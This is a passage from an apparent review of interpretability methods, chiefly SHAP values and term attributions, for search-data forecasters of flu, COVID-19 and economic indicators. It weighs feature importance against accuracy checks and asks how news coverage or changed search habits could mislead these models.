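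If searches have low importance, the GRU may have ignored them, but high importance would not contradict the accuracy results. Suppose a network averages the latest flu rate with an estimate from searches, and the two agree in every ordinary week. Searches correctly receive half the importance, yet a network that uses only past rates is just as accurate in those weeks. If news coverage then doubles the search-based estimate from 2% to 4% while the true rate stays at 2%, the forecast rises to 3%. An input that has high importance but doesn't improve accuracy is therefore a risk, and an analyst needs to measure both importance and accuracy to find it.

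*A Deep Learning Framework for Using Search Engine Data* (2025) may describe such a case. It covers the Chinese city of Langfang and uses one set of Baidu keywords for the epidemic season (October to March) and another for the rest of the year. The researchers kept keywords whose correlation with the flu rate exceeded 0.5. One week ahead, the correlation for "cough" was 0.51 in the epidemic season and 0.04 outside it, while the correlation for "sneeze" was 0.05 in the season and 0.66 outside it. They conclude that people look for basic facts about flu in the epidemic season and for treatments at other times. As in the Hubei study, these correlations describe the data rather than the network.

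The study reports SHAP values for only two groups of inputs, the Baidu keywords (2.487) and past flu rates (3.172). The keywords receive 44% of the total, which the researchers take as confirmation that search data are valuable. But in the results table, the version of the model they explained has an R² of 0.827 with keywords and 0.877 without them. Keywords improved R² in ten of the table's twelve comparisons, although the researchers write that they always helped.

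The figures for this version are also inconsistent. Keywords lowered the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.60 in the epidemic season and from 0.48 to 0.38 in the rest of the year. When the researchers joined the forecasts for the two periods, the error should therefore also have fallen, but the table shows it rising from 0.88 to 1.24. The SHAP values cannot show which figure is wrong, because they measure how much the forecast depends on the keywords, not whether that dependence makes it more accurate.

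*Real-time Prediction of the Daily Incidence of COVID-19* links feature importance to accuracy more directly. The researchers ranked 29 features, trained models on the top one, the top two and so on, and kept between 1 and 25 features depending on the group of countries. Like ROAR, this method tests which inputs are worth collecting rather than how one trained model uses them.

### When accuracy and monitoring are enough

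Some forecasters may need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system can do without one if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting post and avoiding collisions between aircraft. Lipton adds that if trust only means confidence in a model's performance, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy, and warns against giving up predictive power for transparency without good reason.

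Flu nowcasts suit this argument because each estimate can soon be checked against the official rate. Morris and colleagues base their case on accuracy and uncertainty. They started with 20,856 health-related search terms and ranked them by both correlation with flu rates and similarity in meaning to flu. Over four seasons, their best network was more accurate on average with search data than without. They also checked how often the official rate fell within the network's uncertainty intervals. These intervals matter because a surprising forecast might prompt a public health response if its uncertainty is low but be ignored if it is high.

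Such checks can expose a bad model without a list of search terms. In 2017–18, one of the networks built by Morris and colleagues missed the flu rate by 0.88 percentage points on average when forecasting 14 days ahead, compared with 0.38 for their best network. The weaker network was also overconfident across the four flu seasons. Morris and colleagues say health agencies would still need to test the models during live flu seasons before using them.

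A model's record of accuracy covers only the conditions in which it was tested. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needed treatment would have endangered them. Relying on basketball searches to estimate flu carries a similar risk. Accuracy and monitoring are probably enough for routine winter estimates that staff can soon check. They don't support a claim about why people search, and they give little assurance that the model will work in an outbreak unlike those on record.

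### Published forecasters compared

The table includes the OECD tracker (Woloszko) and the study of flu in Hubei (Dang and colleagues). The last column lists the main evidence still missing.

| Study | Claim | What the researchers tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulc and Steele | Term scores are a proxy for importance | Forecast accuracy; whether examples look sensible | Whether scores predict the effect of removing searches |
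| Woloszko | The model's patterns fit economic intuition | Forecast accuracy; whether the contributions look sensible | Whether the Shapley values are faithful and stable |
| Dang and colleagues | A search index improves flu forecasts | Accuracy with and without the index | The contribution of single keywords |
| Aiken and colleagues | Important inputs fit intuition about time and place | Accuracy with and without search data | Whether saliency maps predict the GRU's responses |
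| *A Deep Learning Framework for Using Search Engine Data* | Keywords and past rates both contribute significantly | Accuracy with and without keywords; SHAP values for two groups | The contribution of single keywords; faithfulness of the SHAP values |
| Morris and colleagues | Search data improve accuracy, and the model estimates its own uncertainty | Both, over four seasons | Performance in live use |
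| Mesquita and colleagues | Some groups of terms follow illness and others follow the news | Correlation with cases and media mentions; accuracy against random sets of terms | Individual motives; warnings in real time |

Most tests measure accuracy, even when the claim is about explanation. But many tests of faithfulness would require fewer resources than the forecasting experiments.

### News coverage and changed search habits

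Economists and health agencies want term-level explanations partly because they have to justify their decisions. Aiken and colleagues consider interpretability "key to effective practical use" of these forecasting models in public health. Explanations also let experts apply their own knowledge. For example, an economist who sees that searches about unemployment lowered a growth estimate can check whether a change in benefit rules prompted those searches. Explanations are most needed before the official figures arrive, because nobody can measure the forecast's error until then.

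An analyst could use a list of terms to anticipate a news-driven error only if they knew which searches follow the news. Mesquita and colleagues provide a way to find out by comparing their groups of terms with case numbers and with mentions of flu on television and in the *New York Times*. One group, with nine terms including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", followed cases most closely, while another was more closely linked to media coverage.

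The nine terms also remained useful after the pandemic. In linear models of later flu seasons, they reached an R² of 0.90 to 0.97, while random sets of nine terms averaged 0.56 to 0.81. They beat more than 90% of the random sets in five of six tests, and 60% in the sixth. Choosing terms by correlation with cases sometimes worked better, but the number of terms needed for the best fit ranged from 34 in one period to one ("influenza a") in another.

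Attributions over such groups could give a health official reason to wait before acting, for example if a flu estimate rises from 2% to 4% and the group that follows the news accounts for 1.5 of the two percentage points. But if news coverage leads healthy people to search for "flu symptoms", that term's contribution looks the same as in a real epidemic. The attribution can be faithful and still give no warning, because the model receives only search counts and has no information about why people searched.

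Changed habits are even harder to detect this way. Mesquita and colleagues found that "loss of smell" became significantly less important in their random-forest models of COVID-19 after January 2022, as new variants spread and testing changed. They could see this because they kept retraining the models. A network trained in 2020 and left unchanged would estimate fewer infections when these searches fell, even if infections had not fallen. Its attributions would correctly show that "loss of smell" had lowered the estimate, which readers could mistake for good news. A comparison with official case numbers could reveal the error, and the attributions could then help locate its source.

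It is unknown whether any of this would have worked in time. The flu groups came from the 2009–10 pandemic and passed tests on later seasons, but the COVID-19 groups came from the same three years that the researchers used to evaluate them. A fair test would replay past outbreaks week by week, using only the information available at the time, and count the large errors the attributions flagged and the false alarms they raised. The obvious comparison is with an alarm that counts news stories about flu. If that alarm did as well, an agency would not need attributions for this purpose.
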